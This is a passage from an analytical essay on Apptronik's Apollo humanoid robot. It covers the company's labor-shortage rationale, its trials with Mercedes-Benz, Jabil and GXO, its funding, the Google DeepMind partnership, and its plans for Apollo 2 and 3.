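The evidence for a labor shortage was thin. Cardenas spoke of "huge labor shortages all across the economy", and the press release quoted Ash Sharma, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, who also said logistics companies were short of labor, but neither gave a number of vacancies. The claim about working conditions had better support. The launch-day report described unbearably hot or cold trailers, heavy repetitive lifting, and managers' stories of workers who start and quit on the same day. These are also anecdotes, but they are specific and concern one of the tasks Apptronik had chosen for Apollo.

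An employer whose new hires quit on their first day can find workers but cannot keep them at the wages and in the conditions it offers. Bad working conditions are a good reason to automate a job, but higher pay, air conditioning or a simpler machine might solve the problem as well as a humanoid would.

The last step is the weakest, because nothing in the argument limits the robots to vacant jobs. Koetsier noted that $50,000 was probably less than the full cost of employing someone in the kind of job Apollo would do. If a robot cost less than a worker, an employer would have the same reason to use one whether or not the job was vacant. Apptronik also planned to rent robots by the month according to the hours they worked, which reminded Lazzaro of employing people and seemed likely to start arguments about job losses. Employers would decide whether warehouse workers kept their jobs, though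 Lazzaro thought the workers might be glad to hand over some backbreaking tasks.

Cardenas hoped robots would do more than fill vacancies. In *Hello Apollo* he recalled the economist John Maynard Keynes's prediction of a 15-hour working week and wrote that such a future was now within reach. Robots could not shorten the working week that much by taking only the jobs nobody wanted. They would have to do much of the work that people are now paid for, which is the displacement that his argument about shortages was supposed to rule out.

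When Lazzaro raised the subject, Cardenas said that these were important debates, compared the moment to the arrival of the personal computer and said it was easy to be afraid. He gave Koetsier a fuller answer, saying that as robots make labor cheaper, goods and services will become cheaper too, and people will have more time for their families, their health and their ideas. He cited Darwin, Galileo and Newton as examples of what people can do with free time, and said they could think because they were wealthy. A warehouse worker who loses a job to a robot would have free time but no such wealth, and Cardenas did not say what would replace the part of the lost wage that cheaper goods don't cover.

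## Turning Apollo into a product, 2024 to 2026

When Cardenas launched the first Apollo in August 2023, he hoped to have it on sale by the end of 2024. The logistics company GXO now plans its first deployment for late 2027, if trials that begin that year go well. Since the launch, Apptronik has raised more than $900 million, signed up three large companies to try the robot, built a second version and started on a third.

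### The trials

Cardenas told A3 in October 2025 that an Apptronik pilot has two stages. In the first, the company takes robots to the customer's site and tests whether they can do the task, using measures that make sense for the business. The second covers integration, security, safety and certification, and he saw no point in starting it until the first had succeeded. He said companies were still proving that humanoids could be commercially viable, and nobody yet had one that a customer could put in a workplace and leave to work at the right speed and cost.

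He also argued that humanoids should escape "pilot purgatory", the industry's term for trials that never lead to a sale. In his view, customers will not rearrange their work around a conventional robot unless it is almost perfect, which he put at 99.99% effective, but a humanoid that fits into the existing workplace should face a lower bar. Avoiding the cost of rearrangement does lower the bar, but reliability still matters. A robot that handles 100 items an hour fails about once in 100 hours at 99.99% success, but about once an hour at 99%, and someone has to fix each failure.

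Mercedes-Benz was the first of the three companies. Apptronik announced in March 2024 that the carmaker was testing Apollo, according to The Robot Report. The plan was for the robot to inspect parts while carrying them to assembly workers. All the robots in that pilot had legs, although Cardenas told A3 that customers want their problems solved and do not insist on legs. Results from the trial are scarce, so it is hard to judge how far Apollo got through even the first stage.

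In February 2025, Jabil, a contract manufacturer, agreed to build Apollos and to try them in its own plants on simple jobs such as sorting and delivering parts. If that works, Apollos will help make other Apollos, which was an early dream of the founders. Cardenas told Koetsier that he and Paine used to talk over beers about robots building robots beside the Colorado River, in what he called "Willy Wonka's Robot Factory".

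The work with GXO began in June 2024 as what GXO (2024) called an "early-stage proof-of-concept program". The two companies would first evaluate Apollo in a laboratory and use the results to improve Apptronik's AI model. They would then move the robot to a US distribution center "once ready", with no date or performance target. Cardenas spoke of tasks ranging from carrying boxes to picking single items and scanning barcodes. The first Apollo's simple grippers were poorly suited to the finer tasks.

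### The November 2026 agreement

Robotics & Automation News set out the terms of the expanded partnership:

- Beginning in 2027, the companies will expand their trials of Apollo in working warehouses. The tasks include picking, packing, sorting, and moving cases and totes.
- They plan a first deployment in North America in late 2027.
- They intend to work toward a global rollout of up to 1,000 robots over four years, which GXO would rent under a Robotics-as-a-Service arrangement.

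The deployment and the rollout depend on Apollo meeting agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, so the plan falls short of an order for 1,000 robots. 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on foreign coverage, calls the plan a letter of intent.

The 2027 trials combine what Cardenas describes as the two stages of a pilot. The companies will assess each task for productivity, which belongs to the first stage. The trials are also meant to establish the safety, security and technical requirements for a large deployment, which belongs to the second. More than two years after the laboratory work began, the companies still have to find out which warehouse jobs Apollo can do well enough.

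The best evidence that Apollo can do some of them is one figure from 商傳媒, which reported that the robot reached 96% of the human benchmark in tests of warehouse tasks such as kitting (gathering the items that make up a set). That would be impressive if it held up over a full shift. But the article is a second-hand account and does not give the length of the tests, the error rate or how often a person had to step in.

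Near-human speed does not make a robot worth renting either. At 96% of a person's pace, a robot saves money only if an hour of its work costs less than 96% of an hour of the person's. If the worker costs $25 an hour, the robot must cost less than $24, including rent, repairs and the time of whoever looks after it. 商傳媒 also reported that Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, had already admitted on an earnings call that humanoids had not yet produced a clear return on investment. Apollo may be nearly fast enough at certain tasks and still cost too much overall.

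GXO has more than 1,000 sites and 150,000 employees, so even the full 1,000 robots would be a modest number, about one per site. Kelleher told Brady (2026), in *GXO CEO*, that warehouse turnover was 25% and that the company couldn't find enough workers. The turnover rate is one of the figures Cardenas's argument about labor lacked in 2023. If that rate applied to the whole workforce, about 37,500 people would leave each year.

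Apptronik also has competition at GXO, which was running pilots with five humanoid makers in August 2026. Kelleher was less interested in robots that can run than in hands that can spread their fingers. He wanted a machine strong enough to unload a truck and dexterous enough to sort lipstick. In October, Peachey (2026) reported in *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses* that GXO was extending its work with Apptronik's rival Agility Robotics to two more US sites. Agility's robot, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 containers at a single GXO site in Georgia, according to 商傳媒. This running total is more informative than a percentage from a test because it includes routine days.

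### Investors and customers

Apptronik had raised roughly $400 million by spring 2025. A $520 million extension in February 2026 brought the funding round to more than $935 million, according to *Apptronik Secures $520M Series A-X Extension, Brings Total to $935M with GXO*, a market-news summary. That is over 60 times what Koetsier thought the company had raised when it launched the first Apollo. The new investors included John Deere, AT&T Ventures and the Qatar Investment Authority. NASA lists Capital Factory, the Austin investor that had backed Cardenas's political technology venture, among the company's top investors.

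Google, Mercedes-Benz and GXO all invested again in the extension. Mercedes-Benz and GXO were testing the robot, and Google was supplying its AI. All three know Apollo better than most outsiders do, so it is a good sign that they invested more. But they also gain when other people believe in Apptronik, so their praise is weaker evidence of demand than a paid order from a company with no stake would be.

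Cardenas told Lazzaro in 2023 that he planned to rent out robots, which takes a lot of capital. Customers avoid a large purchase, but Apptronik has to pay for each robot long before the fees cover its cost. At his target of less than $50,000 per robot, building 1,000 would cost up to $50 million, which the company can afford. Building 20,000 would cost up to $1 billion, more than it raised in the entire round.

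### Google DeepMind

Apptronik turned mostly to partners for the AI that it had put off in its early years. In March 2024 it said it was integrating Apollo with a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, and later that year it began working with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

Apptronik supplies the robots and the data they collect, while Google DeepMind supplies Gemini Robotics, a family of AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movement. *Apptronik открыла Robot Park в Остине и представила Apollo 2* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes the arrangement as training those models on data from industry and logistics. Better models should make the robots useful for more tasks, and the robots can then collect data on those tasks.

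Cardenas told Koetsier that he wants to build one of the biggest companies in the world, but that the problem has humbled Apptronik many times, so he would rather share the work with the best researchers than try to do everything. Many of his competitors develop the hardware, software and AI themselves. He also said that the two companies agreed on making the technology good for humanity.

Koetsier objected that what Google learns from Apptronik's robots could help Apptronik's competitors. Cardenas did not dispute this. He said Google had been honest from the start about wanting to build "the Android for robotics", and that its model would go to many partners. He hoped that years of close collaboration gave Apptronik "a special relationship" with Google, and said they would see how it evolved.

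His answer was candid, but it offers Apptronik little protection. He did not say whether its data would stay out of the models that rivals receive. The comparison with smartphones, which Koetsier found encouraging, is good news for Google but less so for Apptronik, because Android phones from different makers run much the same software and have to compete on hardware, price and distribution. If robots go the same way, Apptronik will need a better or cheaper body than its rivals. Relying on Google for the AI also goes against Apptronik's earlier caution about single suppliers.

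### Robot Park, Apollo 2 and Apollo 3

Large language models learned from text that already existed on the internet. No comparable store of robot movements exists, so companies have to produce their own. Apptronik opened Robot Park, a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin, to do this, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*. Cardenas calls it a "data factory", the counterpart of the factory that builds the robots. Many robots practice different activities there, and he would like the public to be able to visit one day. Apptronik plans more such parks around the world. He would not tell Koetsier how many robots the first one holds, so it is hard to judge from its floor area how much data it produces.

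The robots in the park are Apollo 2s. Apptronik had the model from February 2025 but did not show it until June 2026, because it first wanted enough of them working well. Cardenas said he would not wait that long again. The founders had held back before. He told A3 that they had once resolved to show nothing until they had a video that beat Boston Dynamics, and that they were still working towards it. They eventually realized they needed to get better at marketing.

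Cardenas described Apollo 2 as a prototype for larger pilots and for collecting data. Apollo 3 is meant to be the product. He said it would be easier to manufacture in quantity, with more attention to the cost of its parts, and would have better hands and sensors. It would also take a new approach to safety based on "safe perception", which appears to mean detecting people reliably enough to depend on for safety. Apptronik was putting about ten times as many people and resources into Apollo 3 as into any earlier robot. He gave no figures for its speed, strength or price.

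If Apollo 3 is the version that Apptronik means to sell in quantity, GXO would probably rent that one. The 96% figure must then come from an earlier robot with different hands, and Apptronik would have to show that the new one performs at least as well.

### Prototypes at work

"I would argue the industry today is essentially all prototypes", Cardenas told Koetsier in June 2026, though he immediately added that a few early products were starting to appear. He said even Apollo 3 would be a "mature, early product".

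Other accounts give a different impression. NASA Spinoff titled its 2026 article on Apptronik *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines*. In the November announcement, Cardenas spoke of measuring humanoids against operational targets "in live facilities", and Kelleher told Brady that some of the humanoids working at GXO could already sort lipstick.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. "Prototype" describes how finished a robot's design is, and a prototype can still move real parts in a factory. But Cardenas's own description of the pilots is more sober than the headlines. It does not support what readers will probably assume from them, that Apollo has a regular job on the assembly line and that the carmaker pays for it because it is worth the money.

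The available evidence about the rest of the industry supports him. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an article on an investment website, reported that Agility had revenue of only $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its flagship customer. It also quoted an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers had installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working, with most of the others bought for entertainment. Zhou's estimate is rough, but these figures suggest that the industry's products are not yet mature.

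### Actuators and American supply chains

Cardenas told Koetsier that robotics was "the space race of our time" and that the winner would gain in economic competitiveness and national security. He wants the United States to adopt a national robotics strategy and build up the suppliers it would need to make millions of robots. He thinks Texas should become a center of that supply chain for North America.

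He has an interest in a national strategy because it would probably direct money and orders to companies like his, but the technical concern is reasonable. Koetsier suggested that actuators make up about half the cost of a humanoid's components, so a country that imports them depends on other countries for the most important part of the machine. Cardenas said Apptronik had gone through nearly 80 iterations of its own actuators, including versions with liquid cooling and with springs. He promised further announcements in 2026 about moving more of the supply chain to the United States.

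He was more cautious about how many parts Apptronik should make rather than buy. He described this vertical integration as something the company would "earn more of over time" by being selective about what it took on. Together with the Google partnership, this suggests that he thinks Apptronik must control the robot's body, above all its joints.

### Wheels, legs and the order of markets

Cardenas still thinks a two-legged robot can do the most, but by June 2026 he expected to see many wheeled robots in factories and warehouses, especially early on. Apptronik was testing both kinds. Wheels suit long distances and allow longer battery life. Cardenas said Apptronik would have to solve the problem of falls before it could deploy two-legged robots in very large numbers.

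He argues for starting with legs anyway because they are the harder engineering problem. When a robot walks, every movement of its arms affects its balance, so engineers have to control the whole body together. A company that has solved this can put the same upper body on wheels fairly easily, whereas one that starts with wheels would still have to do most of the work to add legs. This is a good argument for a company that is certain to need legs eventually, but a customer who wants boxes moved next year would be paying for research whose benefits come later.

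Cardenas expects the market to develop in three phases, from easier to harder. Logistics and manufacturing come first, because they already use robots and can keep them apart from people while the industry works out safety standards for closer contact. Healthcare, hospitality and retail, where robots begin to mix with the public, come next. Homes and assistive care come last, and he has called assistive care his long-term dream.

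Apptronik has sometimes implied that Apollo's early separation from people was unnecessary. GXO said in a 2024 press release that Apollo's force control and safety zone already allowed it to work "safely around and directly with people". Cardenas gave a more careful and reliable account the following year, when he told A3 that the industry was still working towards standards for that kind of collaboration.

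The order of the phases also postpones the hardest safety problem. Legs are most useful around stairs and clutter, mostly in homes, where a robot could fall on someone untrained and unprepared. Apptronik would learn a great deal about hands, perception and reliability from a fleet of wheeled robots in warehouses, but very little about how to make a robot fall safely. Cardenas told A3 that he wanted a robot to fold his laundry but that it was "certainly early" for humanoids in the home.

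His caution about timing extends to other companies. When Brian Heater, who conducted the A3 interview, alluded to Tesla's optimistic schedules, Cardenas replied that such promises had captured the public's imagination and that the company had eventually delivered much of what it promised, but that the industry could disappoint a lot of people. Humanoid makers had spent years winning back credibility after the DARPA Robotics Challenge.

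In October 2025 Cardenas told A3 that Apptronik would have tens of thousands of robots in the world within five years, perhaps more. The GXO plan, if it succeeds completely, would account for 1,000 of them by about the same date, so at least nine more agreements of that size would have to succeed as well. He also called the next two years critical for showing that humanoids could earn a positive return on a first set of tasks. That period ends in October 2027, shortly before GXO plans to deploy its first Apollos.
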